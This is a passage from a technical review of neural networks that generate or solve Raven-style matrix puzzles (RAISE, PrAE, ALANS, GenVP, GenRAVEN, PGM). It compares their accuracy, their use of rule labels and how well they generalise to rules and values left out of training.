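GPT2 can calculate both factors for any panel, but there are too many possible panels to try them all. It would have to sample candidates from the first factor and weight them by the second, much as TDS does, so its score would also depend on the sampler. Gupta and colleagues give an extreme example of the same problem, in which a model that reads s before f(s) can easily continue from s to f(s), but going from f(s) back to s is practically impossible.

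A fair comparison of the two families would therefore include gaps in several positions, and RAISE, for one, can fill gaps in any position. Each position needs its own chance baseline because moving the gap can change how many answers are correct. Under the rule AND on shape, for example, the third panel contains only the shapes found in both of the first two. If the first panel has circles and triangles and the second has circles and squares, the third must have only circles. But if the second panel is missing, the first has circles and triangles, and the third has only circles, then the second must have circles and no triangles. It may also have any combination of the other five shapes, so 2⁵ = 32 sets of shapes would be correct.

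## Generators with built-in rule variables

Some generators have separate internal variables for a panel's attributes and for the rules that govern them. These are called latent variables because the network has to infer them from the pictures. To complete a matrix, such a network estimates the attributes of the eight context panels, picks a rule for each attribute, applies the rules and draws the result. DiT and GPT2, by contrast, have no component reserved for rules. If either has learned addition on size, that knowledge is stored in the same weights that handle everything else, and researchers can only infer it from the output.

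With this design, anyone can see which rule the network selected. But the designers decide in advance that each attribute follows its own rule and, in several of these models, how many kinds of rule there are. Most of the models also train on rule annotations, which are labels for the relation that governs each attribute. A high score can therefore reflect what the designers supplied as well as what the network learned.

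### One function per attribute

The 2020 model by Pekar and colleagues compresses the context panels into a single code and generates an image from it, with no separate variable for each rule. It is also trained to predict a 12-bit label describing the matrix's rules, and to make its image more similar to the right answer than to the seven distractors. Similarity is measured by how the panels fit into the third row and column, because two panels can look completely different and both be correct. The network therefore receives information about the rules, but nothing in its design separates size from colour, or either of them from the rule.

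*Raven's Progressive Matrices Completion with Latent Gaussian Process Priors* introduced that separation in 2021. Its encoder turns each panel into a short list of numbers, and each number has its own rule, which is a function of the panel's place in the matrix:

z_d(i, j) = f_d(row i, column j)

Here z_d(i, j) is the d-th number for the panel in row i and column j. The model assumes that each f_d comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that, in this model, favours smooth ones. Given eight panels, the best estimate for the ninth is

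μ = Rᵀ C⁻¹ t

where t holds the eight known values, C describes how closely the positions of the context panels are related to each other, and R how closely each is related to the missing position. The estimate is thus a weighted sum of the known values.

The model needed no rule annotations and little data. About 500 training matrices were enough for triangles that changed in size and shade, and 5,000 for circles with a black sector. Although the researchers trained it only to predict the bottom-right panel, it could fill a gap anywhere in the matrix. When they removed a whole row, it drew a new one with the right kind of progression but different sizes and colours from the original. The new row was a sensible answer because the other rows don't determine those values. The model could also generate whole matrices from scratch.

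But all the attributes in these experiments changed continuously, and the only rules were progressions in equal steps. A smooth function suits a triangle that grows steadily along a row much better than it suits RAVEN's distribute-three rule, where sizes such as 3, 6, 4 in one row and 4, 3, 6 in the next don't form a smooth pattern. This may be why the model did so badly on RAVEN.

The same group's next model, CLAP, from *Compositional Law Parsing with Latent Random Functions* (2022), made the functions interchangeable. By swapping functions between two scenes of moving balls, the researchers could exchange the law governing the balls' appearance without changing their motion. They could also combine functions from different matrices to make a matrix with a new set of rules. CLAP still scored only 17.5% on RAVEN and 32.8% on I-RAVEN in later tests.

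### Rules written by hand

Two models from 2021 took the opposite approach and supplied much of the reasoning in advance. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, introduced PrAE, which uses a neural network only to recognise objects. For each panel, the network gives a probability for every possible number, shape, size and colour. A program then compares these probabilities with a list of rules that the researchers wrote out as formulas:

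P(rule r | context panels) ∝ Σ P(v₁) × P(v₂) × … × P(v₈)

The sum runs over all sequences of eight values, v₁ to v₈, that obey the rule, and each P(vᵢ) is the probability that panel i has the value vᵢ. The program then applies the most probable rule to the last row. Suppose the network gives the seventh panel a 90% chance of having one object and a 10% chance of having two, and the eighth panel an 80% chance of having two and a 20% chance of having three. If the rule is addition, the ninth panel has three objects with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, four with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and five with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

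This approach handles uncertainty well when there are few objects, but the errors add up when there are many. A PrAE model trained only on RAVEN's two-by-two layout recognised the size of single objects with 71% accuracy on both that layout and the three-by-three one. However, it found the correct size rule in 90.5% of the two-by-two matrices and only 65.3% of the three-by-three ones.

PrAE can produce a panel, but RAVEN's rendering program draws it. The PrAE paper acknowledges that the model needs strong prior knowledge of the rules, and that an ideal method would learn them on its own.

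Their next model, ALANS, goes part of the way. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*, represent each attribute value as a matrix of numbers. The value k becomes MᵏM₀, where M₀ stands for zero and multiplying by M moves up one value. The model then looks for an operator T that turns the first two panels of a complete row into the third, by minimising

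Σ ‖A₁ T A₂ − A₃‖² + λ‖T‖²

over the two complete rows, where A₁, A₂ and A₃ represent the values in a row's three panels and λ controls a penalty on large operators. In the simplest case, M₀ and T both leave everything unchanged, and the product MᵃMᵇ = Mᵃ⁺ᵇ is ordinary addition. The model solves for a new T in every puzzle and applies it to the last row. So the researchers specify what form a rule can take, such as two panels combining into a third, but not the rule itself.

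That flexibility seems to have reduced accuracy. When Shi and colleagues compared the two models on RAVEN, PrAE scored 80.0% and ALANS 54.3%, even though they started ALANS from its creators' published weights because it hardly learned without them.

### How RAISE fills a panel

RAISE (Rule Abstraction and Selection), by Shi and colleagues, replaces the hand-written rules with learned ones. It stores a small set of "atomic rules", each a set of network weights, and selects one for each attribute.

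**Encode.** A convolutional network turns each context panel x_s into eight "concepts" of eight numbers each, without looking at the other panels:

z_s^c ~ N(μ_s^c, σ²I), with μ_s¹, …, μ_s⁸ = encoder(x_s)

Here c numbers the concepts, and the normal distribution N adds a little noise. Ideally one concept encodes size, another colour, and so on.

**Select.** For each concept, RAISE arranges the values from the context panels in a 3-by-3 grid, Z^c, with zeros in the gap. It summarises the rows and columns of the grid and turns the summary into probabilities for the stored rules, from which it draws one:

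r^c ~ Categorical(π₁^c, …, π_K^c)

where K is the number of rules, four for RAVEN.

**Execute.** A small convolutional network h applies the chosen rule. The network has the same structure for every rule, but its weights ψ depend on which rule RAISE has picked:

z_t^c ~ N(h(Z^c; ψ_r), σ²I), with r = r^c

**Decode.** Another network turns the eight predicted concepts into a picture of the missing panel, x_t.

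In the I-RAVEN puzzle described earlier, one number takes the values 3, 4 and 6 in every row, while the other two stay constant within each row. RAISE would ideally pick the distribute-three rule for the first number and the constant rule for the others. Since all concepts share the stored rules, RAISE can also use what it learns about the constant rule from colour for size.

The training objective has four parts:

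L = L_rec − β₁R_pred − β₂R_rule + β₃L_sup

L_rec rewards an accurate picture. R_pred penalises differences between the predicted concepts and those the encoder finds in the true ninth panel. R_rule penalises differences between the rule RAISE selects from eight panels and the one it selects from all nine. RAISE makes the nine-panel selection by trying every stored rule and giving more weight to those that predict the true panel well, which also helps prevent it from using one rule for everything. L_sup rewards agreement with the rule annotations.

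### What the labels tell RAISE

RAISE scored 90.0% on RAVEN and 92.1% on I-RAVEN by choosing the candidate nearest to its predicted concepts. Its training included rule annotations but no answer sets, so it could not learn shortcuts from the candidate answers.

An annotation such as [2, 1, 3] means that the first attribute follows relation 2, the second follows relation 1 and the third follows relation 3. It does not define the relations or identify the attributes, so RAISE matches its concepts to attributes by choosing the assignment that best fits the labels. But the labels reveal how many governed attributes there are, which of them follow the same relation, and how many relations exist. Shi and colleagues set K by counting the distinct labels.

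They use annotations to improve the concepts, since rules can only be as good as the concepts they act on, and to stabilise training. PrAE uses annotations for a similar reason. Early in training, its recognition network produced no meaningful attributes, so the reasoning program had no useful input.

The next table gives RAISE's accuracy on each RAVEN layout, with and without labels, and the accuracy of a standard transformer that had neither labels nor rule variables.

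| Layout | Share of matrices with labels | RAISE with labels | RAISE without labels | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 5% | 99.2% | 30.2% | 98.4% |
| Side by side | 5% | 98.5% | 47.9% | 67.0% |
| One above another | 5% | 99.3% | 87.0% | 60.9% |
| One inside another | 5% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 14.5% |
| Grid inside an object | 20% | 89.3% | 56.9% | 13.5% |
| Two-by-two grid | 100% | 68.2% | 30.4% | 14.7% |
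| Three-by-three grid | 100% | 77.7% | 32.0% | 11.6% |
| **Average, RAVEN** | | **90.0%** | **54.5%** | **40.1%** |
| **Average, I-RAVEN** | | **92.1%** | **67.7%** | **64.0%** |

Labelling 5% of the training matrices, or 300 of the 6,000 in each layout, increases RAISE's accuracy on the one-object layout from 30.2% to 99.2%. With so few labels, RAISE must have learned most of what each rule does from the unlabelled pictures. PrAE and ALANS had labels for every matrix.

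Without labels, RAISE does worst on the simplest layout, where the transformer is nearly perfect, and best with one object inside another, where the transformer is close to chance. Separate rule variables are evidently not needed to solve the easy puzzles, and they do not guarantee success. On I-RAVEN, whose distractors make small errors matter less, unlabelled RAISE beats the transformer by only 3.7 points on average.

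Much of the benefit of rule variables may therefore be that they can be trained with the labels. Shi and colleagues gave the transformer no labels because it has no variable for the type of rule. But they could have made the comparison fairer by adding a classifier that predicts the labels, as Pekar and colleagues did in their model.

Random variation in objects' attributes also contributes to the low scores on grids. Without it, RAISE scored between 87.6% and 95.8% on the three grid layouts with only 20% of the labels.

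### Gaps anywhere and the odd panel out

PrAE, ALANS and the model by Pekar and colleagues can fill only the bottom-right panel. RAISE can fill a missing panel at any position, or two at once, because it puts zeros in place of missing panels and the network h predicts values for every position. When one panel was missing at any position and there were seven distractors, RAISE chose the correct answer at least 97% of the time on six of the seven RAVEN layouts, and 89.8% of the time on the two-by-two grid. With two panels missing, its accuracy was between 87.5% and 99.9%.

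These scores are not comparable with the 90.0% for the bottom-right panel, because the distractors in this test were easier to rule out. On the three-by-three grid, RAISE scored 97.0% with these distractors and 77.7% with RAVEN's own. The comparison with the transformer is more informative, since both models had the same distractors. The transformer roughly matched RAISE on the simpler layouts but scored only 30.3% and 24.3% on the two grids, where RAISE had labels for every matrix.

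RAISE can also find a panel that breaks the rules. In this odd-one-out test, the researchers replace the ninth panel of a complete matrix with a distractor. RAISE then removes each panel in turn, predicts it from the other eight and compares the prediction with the actual panel. In one example, the distractor was black instead of white. The error was largest in the ninth panel's seventh concept, which RAISE had learned to use for colour. Errors in that concept were also higher in the rest of the last row, because the distractor had distorted those predictions.

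A change of colour disturbed only the colour concept, which is good evidence that the concepts are separate, at least in the examples shown. Shi and colleagues don't report how often RAISE finds the right panel. A later model from the same group, UCGS-T, found the odd panel among nine in 33.6% of puzzles built from RAVEN's rules, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

### GenVP: from rules to pixels

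RAISE needs a partly filled matrix to work from. Basioti, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *GenVP*, built a model that can start from a list of rules and generate the whole matrix. Its variables form a hierarchy:

- R, a table with a row for each attribute, which states whether the attribute is constant, follows a progression, arithmetic or distribute-three rule, or has no rule;
- Z_r, a code for each row of the matrix;
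- Z_o, the part of each panel's code that the rules affect;
- Z_ō, the part that the rules leave free, such as the angle of the objects;
- Z, the complete code for each panel, made by joining Z_o and Z_ō;
- X, the nine pictures.

The probability of a matrix and all its latent variables is the product of the steps from top to bottom:

p(R) p(Z_r | R) p(Z_o | Z_r) p(Z_ō) p(Z | Z_o, Z_ō) p(X | Z)

GenVP makes a new matrix by following these steps from R to X. Different random values for Z_ō give different matrices with the same rules. A second set of networks analyses an existing matrix by working from the pictures back to R.

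The last step of that analysis combines several predictions of the rules. One predictor uses the codes of all nine panels, another leaves out one panel at a time, a third leaves out one row at a time, and a fourth uses the row codes Z_r. GenVP averages their outputs or, in some tests, combines them with another network. Basioti and colleagues found that the nine-panel predictor solved only 48.7% of RAVEN puzzles by itself, compared with 93.2% for the row-code predictor and 95.0% for the full mixture. They suspected that it inferred the rules from the first two rows and ignored the candidate in the third, whereas a predictor with less information has to use the third row.

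Leaving out the wrong panel causes the opposite problem. Suppose the numbers of objects are 1, 2, 3 in the first row and 2, 2, 4 in the second, so the rule is addition. A last row of 3, 2, 4 breaks the rule, but a predictor that doesn't see the middle panel can't tell, because the row could be 3, 1, 4, which follows it. Predictors that left out the seventh or eighth panel scored below 17%.

Contrastive training then teaches GenVP to distinguish matrices with different rules. After an initial phase on correct matrices only, training tries to increase

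g = ‖M ⊙ (R̂₁ − R₂)‖² − ‖M̄ ⊙ (R̂₁ − R₂)‖²

where R̂₁ is the rule table that GenVP infers for one matrix and R₂ is the labelled table for another. M selects the entries where the two matrices' labels differ, M̄ selects the rules they share, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. So the inferred table moves away from the other matrix's rules where the two should differ and towards them where they should agree. The model also compares each correct matrix with seven spoiled copies, made by putting each distractor in the ninth place. In the labels for these copies, the attribute that the distractor changed has no rule.

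This training raised GenVP's score on RAVEN from 50.5% to 94.7%, and with it the model scored 96.1% on I-RAVEN. Basioti and colleagues explain that the initial phase shows the model only correct matrices, so it gets no practice at rejecting wrong answers. They removed both kinds of comparison at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the distractors.

### Choosing without drawing

The 94.7% measures how well GenVP chooses among given answers, not how well it generates panels, since it solves puzzles without generating any. It puts each of the eight candidates in the gap, infers the rules of the completed matrix and picks the candidate that gives the most rules. If a matrix has rules for shape, size and colour, for instance, the right candidate completes all three, while one with the wrong colour completes only two. Basioti and colleagues adopted this method because they noticed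 that the correct answer tends to form the most rules with the matrix's other panels.

Rating candidates is a legitimate way to solve a multiple-choice puzzle, and it avoids the weaknesses of nearest-candidate scoring. The counting method rates each candidate's matrix separately, so it can't simply pick the most common values in the answer set. A GenVP model trained on RAVEN scored 97.3% on RAVEN-FAIR, which makes such a shortcut unlikely. But the older multiple-choice solvers also rate candidates, and a network could rate every candidate correctly without being able to draw any of them.

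GenVP is therefore being tested on recognising an answer, while RAISE has to produce one. Even so, RAISE's published scores are higher on the layout with a grid inside an object, at 89.3% and 96.0% against GenVP's 86.0% and 90.1%. Basioti and colleagues got lower scores for RAISE on that layout when they trained it themselves.

The same issue affects GenVP's most striking result, a score of 85.5% on the neutral split of PGM, where RAISE scored 22.4%. In this split, the training and test puzzles have the same kinds of rules and values. PGM is hard for generators because often only one or two attributes follow a rule, so a huge number of panels would be correct. The network must also identify which attributes have a rule, whereas in RAVEN shape, size and colour always have one. Basioti and colleagues credit GenVP's success to its separate variables for irrelevant attributes, its mixture of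 predictors and its contrastive training. They add that RAISE depends on a single choice of rule, so a wrong choice always produces a wrong panel.

These explanations are plausible, but the two models also had different tasks. RAISE had to draw a panel that was closer to the correct candidate than to any distractor, even though attributes not governed by rules could vary at random. GenVP only had to judge whether each candidate followed the rules, and it had been trained on distractors. Its 85.5% score also relied on an extra network, trained on PGM's answer sets to combine the rule predictions. With a simple weighted average instead, GenVP scored 79.5%.

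A footnote in the same paper reports 82.9% on this split for the 2020 model by Pekar and colleagues, which has no separate rule variables, so the advance looks smaller. That score probably comes from the part of the model that rates candidates, which would make it the right comparison for GenVP. To show that GenVP is better at generating answers, the researchers would have to score panels it generated for PGM puzzles, and they don't report doing so.

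### When a generator grades itself

Basioti and colleagues tested generation on RAVEN. They gave GenVP a table of rules, had it draw a whole matrix, and then used its own inference networks to read the rules back from the pictures. They call the percentage of attributes for which the recovered rules matched the original table "coherence", and it was 78.0%.

They argue that the inference networks are suitable for checking generated matrices because they identify the rules in real test matrices with 97.0% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the layout. But generated matrices can contain flaws that real ones don't. The inference networks were also trained together with the generator, so they may share its mistakes. If the model represents two neighbouring sizes with nearly the same code, the generator may draw one in place of the other and the inference networks may not detect the error. They could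 also reject correct matrices, for instance if a shape is slightly blurred. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 78.0%. An independently trained network would be a better check, and a program that measured the objects and tested the rules directly would be better still.

Because coherence counts single attributes, it also doesn't directly measure how many matrices are entirely correct. Coherence was 76.1% on the layout with two objects side by side, where each object has one rule each for shape, size and colour, making six rules. If errors were independent, all six rules would hold in 0.761⁶ ≈ 19% of matrices. With a single object and three rules, the share would be 0.834³ ≈ 58%. Errors probably cluster in some matrices, which would raise both figures, but many matrices must still break at least one rule. The most difficult cases were progression, arithmetic and distribute-three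 rules on number and position in grids.

GenVP's 78.0% is also not comparable with the C3 of 70.9% that SiT-S/1 reached on GenRAVEN. SiT-S/1's output counted toward C3 if any one rule held in all three rows, whereas GenVP had to follow a given rule for each of several attributes. But GenVP was trained with labels and graded its own output, while SiT-S/1 was trained without labels and had its output checked by a program.

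GenVP scored higher, at 93.0%, when it generated several alternative answers for the last panel of a real matrix. This score is even less reliable, because the first two rows already reveal the rules and a judge can identify them correctly while ignoring the new panel. Basioti and colleagues suspected that the predictor that uses all nine panels does this. In the weighted average, about a ninth of the weight goes to predictors that aren't given the last panel at all.

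### Without rule labels

GenVP also depends on rule annotations. It learns to infer rules from them, and they let a user request a matrix that follows a given rule, such as constant shape. Its contrastive training also uses information about which attribute each distractor changed. The table below compares accuracy on RAVEN with and without rule labels. Most of the scores without labels come from *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, which retrained the older models.

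| Model | With rule labels | Without rule labels | Uses answer sets in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | 80.0% | 13.6% | yes |
| ALANS | 54.3% | 50.1% | yes |
| RAISE | 90.0% | 54.5% | no |
| GenVP | 94.7% | 70.3% | yes |
| UCGS-T | – | 64.6% | no |

PrAE's accuracy falls almost to the 12.5% expected from guessing, even though it has the correct rules built in. Built-in rules evidently don't help a network that hasn't learned to recognise the attributes. ALANS loses little accuracy, but it may have benefited from earlier labels if this test also started from its published weights. GenVP does best, but its lead over RAISE shrinks from 15.8 points on RAVEN to 6.1 on I-RAVEN, where it scored 73.8% without labels.

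UCGS-T, the model introduced in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, keeps separate variables for concepts but has no stored list of rules. A single transformer predicts the ninth value of each concept from its eight context values, one concept at a time. Without labels, it scored 64.6% on RAVEN and 38.1% on PGM, compared with 54.5% and 14.0% for RAISE. A simpler transformer that used the same image patches without dividing them into concepts scored 21.0% and 15.6%. The models differ in other ways, but these scores suggest that separating the concepts helps a network more than giving it a fixed set of rules to choose from.

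## Rules, attributes and values left out of training

Most of the scores so far come from tests on new matrices whose rules and values had all appeared in training. A network can do very well on these and still be unable to use a rule anywhere else. The standard transformer that Shi and colleagues compared with RAISE scored 98.4% on RAVEN's layout with one central object. When they removed every matrix with constant size from training and tested it only on such matrices, it scored 12.1%, although it had still trained on constant shape, constant colour and three other relations applied to size. It may have drawn the right shape and colour, since a wrong size is enough to make an answer match a distractor, but it had not learned "constant" as a rule that applies to any attribute.

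Stronger tests deliberately leave something out of training. From the mildest change to the most radical, a test can use:

- values between those in training, such as size 3 after training on sizes 2 and 4;
- values beyond the training range;
- a familiar relation applied to an attribute that it never governed in training;
- a relation that never appeared in training at all.

### PGM's eight regimes

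Barrett and colleagues built eight versions of PGM, called regimes, each with 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. Each rule in PGM is a triple of relation, object type and attribute. The table gives the accuracy of their 2018 baseline, WReN (the Wild Relation Network), trained with and without rule labels, and of GenVP, which Basioti and colleagues tested in 2025.

| Regime | What the test puzzles contain | WReN | WReN with labels | GenVP |
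|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | only familiar rules and values | 62.6% | 76.9% | 85.5% |
| Interpolation | colours and sizes between those in training | 64.4% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Extrapolation | colours and sizes from the upper half of the range, after training on the lower half | 17.2% | 15.5% | 16.2% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | two familiar triples that never occurred together (40 of 400 pairs) | 41.9% | 56.3% | 78.6% |
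| Held-out attribute pairs | rules on two attributes that never had rules in the same puzzle (4 of 20 pairs) | 27.2% | 51.7% | 73.2% |
| Held-out triples | a triple that never occurred (7 of 29) | 19.0% | 20.1% | 15.5% |
| Held-out line type | a rule on the type of line, which no training rule governed | 14.4% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Held-out shape colour | a rule on the colour of shapes, which no training rule governed | 12.5% | 13.0% | 12.8% |

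Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing scores between regimes, because some test sets are harder than others. It is safer to compare the test score within a regime to the score on validation puzzles, which are new but follow the same rules and values as the training set. In the extrapolation regime, WReN scored 69.3% on validation puzzles and 17.2% on test puzzles. Training with rule labels raised the validation score to 93.6%, but the test score fell slightly.

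GenVP was also trained with rule labels, so the middle column of scores is the fairer comparison. It scored more than 20 points higher than WReN on both regimes that combine familiar triples in new ways. It did slightly worse on interpolation, and neither network scored above about 20% in the last three regimes or on extrapolation. Guessing gives 12.5%, but a network given the eight candidates without the matrix reached 22.4% on the neutral regime. Scores of 16% or 17% are therefore no evidence that GenVP applied a rule.

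A simple explanation for the failure on shape colour is that no training rule governed it. Colour either stayed fixed or varied at random, so a network trained on a million such puzzles can be expected to learn to ignore it. GenVP even has separate variables for attributes that don't matter. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who had learned XOR on the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it on the colour of shapes, though they add that people might be unsure what XOR on size means.

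### Values the network has never seen

Interpolation is a weaker test than it seems, because a network can solve the puzzle without representing the new values. Suppose a network trains on sizes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and treats each new size as the trained size just below it. A progression of 1, 3, 5 then becomes 0, 2, 4, which is still a progression, and equal sizes remain equal.

The same tendency makes extrapolation fail. If a network trained on sizes 0 to 4 treats every larger size as 4, the progression 5, 7, 9 becomes 4, 4, 4, and the differences between the sizes are lost before the network can apply any rule. Barrett and colleagues suggested an explanation of this kind for WReN, and the test scores alone can't rule it out.

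Basioti and colleagues trained GenVP and RAISE on RAVEN puzzles with the usual values, then changed one attribute in the test puzzles. This makes it easier to tell failures of perception from failures of reasoning.

| Test puzzles | GenVP | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar values | 94.7% | 89.0% |
| New angles | 90.2% | 62.4% |
| New sizes between the old ones | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| New colours between the old ones | 69.2% | 68.0% |
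| New sizes, some outside the old range | 45.0% | 28.5% |

Angles are the most informative case because no rule in RAVEN governs them. RAISE lost more than 26 points on new angles even though the reasoning required was unchanged, so the loss must come from how it encodes the pictures.

The average for new colours combines two very different results. On five layouts, GenVP averaged 91.2%, compared with 95.4% for familiar colours, and RAISE's accuracy did not drop. On the two layouts with one object inside another or a grid inside an object, GenVP scored 18.0% and 10.8%. Both networks had seen only white outer objects in training, but the test made them grey, so these scores are very weak evidence of how well either network learned the rules.

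For unseen sizes outside the training range, the number of size rules in a puzzle seems to predict GenVP's score better than how small the objects are. Basioti and colleagues attribute the errors to objects so small that GenVP can't extract their features, but this can't fully explain the results. The three-by-three grid has some of the smallest objects, yet GenVP's score there fell by only 16 points, from 84.1% to 68.3%. With two objects side by side, it fell from 99.7% to 48.1%. GenVP scored 72.3% with one central object, so if it had to succeed twice independently, it would score about 0.723² ≈ 52%, close to the result for two objects.

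This test is also only partly extrapolation. Training sizes ran from 0.4 to 0.9, and the eight test sizes ran from 0.25 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, so five of them lie within the training range. If the rule is constant size and each row's size is drawn uniformly from the eight, about a quarter of the puzzles, (5/8)³, contain only sizes within that range.

### One missing pairing or six

A test that uses familiar values but pairs a relation with a new attribute avoids much of this trouble with perception. Shi and colleagues made two such tests from RAVEN. One used the layout with a central object and left constant size out of training. The other used the layout with one object inside another and left out the six pairings of arithmetic and distribute-three with the inner object's shape, size and colour.

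| Model | Constant size left out | Six pairings left out |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| PrAE | 99.8% | 40.5% |
| ALANS | 46.9% | 33.4% |
| CLAP | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Transformer | 12.1% | 15.8% |

RAISE scores 99.2%, the same as when nothing is left out of training. This is evidence of transfer, but only for "constant", the simplest relation. RAISE's shared set of stored rules makes this transfer fairly easy, because "constant" only requires copying a value, whatever the numbers in the code mean.

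Arithmetic is harder to carry over. A stored rule that adds the outer object's sizes will add the inner object's sizes only if RAISE encodes both in a compatible way, which training doesn't require. In the second test, RAISE was trained on arithmetic and distribute-three only for the outer object's shape and size.

The second test also leaves much less training data. If all four relations are equally common, three-quarters of the matrices in the first test have no missing pairing and can stay in the training set. In the second, two of the four relations are excluded for each of the three inner attributes, so only (1/2)³, or one matrix in eight, can stay. A test puzzle then has 1.7 unfamiliar pairings on average instead of one.

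PrAE's result suggests that the loss of training data matters a great deal. PrAE has formulas for arithmetic and distribute-three built in, so it doesn't need to learn them, but its score still fell from 95.8% on the ordinary version of this layout to 40.5%. Its object-recognition network presumably learned less from the smaller and less varied training set. The same could be true of RAISE, in which case 56.1% understates how well its rules transfer.

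Basioti and colleagues trained GenVP on the same two training sets, and it scored 100% and 47.5%. (They describe the single missing rule as constant shape in one place and constant size in another.) But they tested it on the original test puzzles, which include familiar pairings. If one puzzle in eight was familiar and GenVP solved all of those, a score of 47.5% means it solved only about 40% of the others.

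### Five missing rules in GenRAVEN

The networks in GenRAVEN receive integers, so their results don't depend on perception. Wang and colleagues left five rules out of training, each combining a relation and an attribute that the networks had seen in other rules. In their first report, a 2024 conference abstract, the diffusion model DiT-S/1 completed 28.7% of puzzles with familiar rules and 8.2% of those with the left-out rules, on which random panels score 3.5%.

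They take this as a sign that the model generalises to new rules. But if constant colour was one of the five rules, a model could score at least 20% by copying the eighth panel, or by reliably transferring "constant" to colour and failing on the other four rules. So 8.2% suggests occasional success at best. Separate scores for the five rules would show which ones the model sometimes got right.

In the longer paper by Wang and colleagues, diffusion models did about as well as GPT2 or better on the rules left out of training, although GPT2 was far ahead on completion overall. Increasing the training data from 400 to 400,000 matrices per rule greatly improved completion on the 35 training rules but hardly changed it on the missing ones. An experiment that varied the number of rules instead, training on 10, 20 or 30 of the 40, would better show what helps a network transfer a relation.

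The results for generation from scratch seem to conflict. The 2024 abstract reports that rows and whole matrices followed rules left out of training more often than chance would produce. The longer paper reports that, after training, some single rows followed these rules, but no matrix followed one in all three rows.

The rows with constant colour could have arisen by chance. If a network gives all objects in a panel the same colour but picks each panel's colour at random from ten, one row in a hundred will have constant colour. That is far more often than in rows of purely random values, but all three rows would have constant colour in only one matrix in a million. Chance would therefore explain why there are isolated rows but no fully consistent matrices. A model that had transferred the "constant" rule to colour and used it when generating should sometimes apply it in all three rows, as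 it does with familiar rules.

### When avoiding a rule is correct

Wang and colleagues found that, early in training, DiT-S/1 generated the rules in its training data and the rules left out of it at similar rates. As training went on, the familiar rules became more common and the missing ones rarer. The researchers describe this as early over-generalisation, which the model later learns to restrain.

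It is tempting to see the later stage as a loss of ability, but the training set gives the model excellent grounds for it. If all 40 rules were equally likely, the probability of drawing 140,000 matrices without meeting any of the five would be

(35/40)¹⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸¹¹⁹

Any learner that treats the training matrices as a fair sample should infer that the rules left out of them don't occur. GenRAVEN's program may also have removed accidental cases, since it redraws the ungoverned attributes whenever they follow a second rule. If so, a generator that reproduces its training distribution perfectly would never produce a row that follows a left-out rule.

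The early stage is harder to interpret. Favero and colleagues found that a diffusion model tends to learn local structure first, and many rules share the same local structure. Panels with uniform colours, for instance, fit both a constant-colour rule and a progression. The model could therefore produce both kinds of row at similar rates before it has learned either rule. To distinguish this from real transfer, researchers would have to check whether early matrices repeat a rule left out of training across rows more often than they would if each row matched it independently by chance.

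The later decline does not look like copying either. In their study of even-or-odd rules, Wang and colleagues compared how well a diffusion model removed noise from training images, unseen images that obeyed the rule, and random images. At first there was no difference. Then the model improved on all the rule-obeying images, seen or unseen, and much later it became better on the training images than on the unseen ones. GenRAVEN's decline resembles the middle stage, since DiT-S copied no training rows. The same measurement on matrices that follow rules left out of training would show whether the model handles them like other unseen valid matrices or like random ones.

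In other tasks, generalisation comes late instead of fading. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) studied image generators that receive a label for colour and size. It reports that, when asked for a combination missing from training, the generators first drew something close to a familiar one, which delayed their success. Stopping training early would have hidden an ability that appeared later. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that the error on unseen combinations can fall more than once early in training, with rises in between.

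In these generators, however, the label requests the missing combination, whereas DiT-S/1 gets no such request when it generates matrices from scratch.

### Attributes that follow only one relation

In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) adapted PGM's idea to I-RAVEN. In each of their ten regimes, one or two attributes follow a single relation throughout training and only other relations in the test. For example, shape might stay constant in every training row and follow progression, arithmetic or distribute-three in the test. Four regimes hold one attribute constant in training, with number and position counted together. Three hold two attributes constant, and the last three restrict colour to one relation other than constant.

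Nearly all of the 13 networks tested choose an answer instead of generating one. The table gives the results for SCL, a small network with the highest average over the ten regimes.

| Restricted attribute | Its relation in training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and number | constant | 94.7% | 76.7% |
| Size | constant | 94.0% | 65.6% |
| Colour | constant | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| Shape | constant | 95.9% | 49.5% |
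| Colour and size | constant | 94.2% | 40.8% |
| Size and shape | constant | 97.2% | 33.5% |
| Colour and shape | constant | 96.4% | 32.0% |
| Colour | progression | 88.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour | distribute-three | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Colour | arithmetic | 85.0% | 60.0% |

Some of these test scores look respectable next to a guessing rate of 12.5%, but that is the wrong comparison. On I-RAVEN, a solver that handles two of the three altered attributes and guesses the third is right half the time. SCL's 49.5% for shape is no better than that. With two restricted attributes the rate is about 25%, and SCL scored between 32.0% and 40.8%. Only the results for size and colour alone, at around 65%, suggest much transfer. (The exact rate depends on the layout, because puzzles with two objects have more attributes to alter.)

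The 76.7% for position and number is inflated in a different way. In four of the seven layouts the objects can't move, so nothing changes between training and test, and the networks were close to perfect on those layouts. If SCL scored 100% on those four, it averaged about 46% on the other three.

Perception is a less likely cause of the errors here than in PGM's extrapolation regime, because the restricted attribute takes its usual values in training and the networks must detect them to pick the right candidate. But the networks never have to work out which relation applies to that attribute, because there is only one. Shape never changes along a row in any training puzzle, for example, and a network that has learned this as a rule will get test puzzles wrong when shape does change.

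### Relations missing from training altogether

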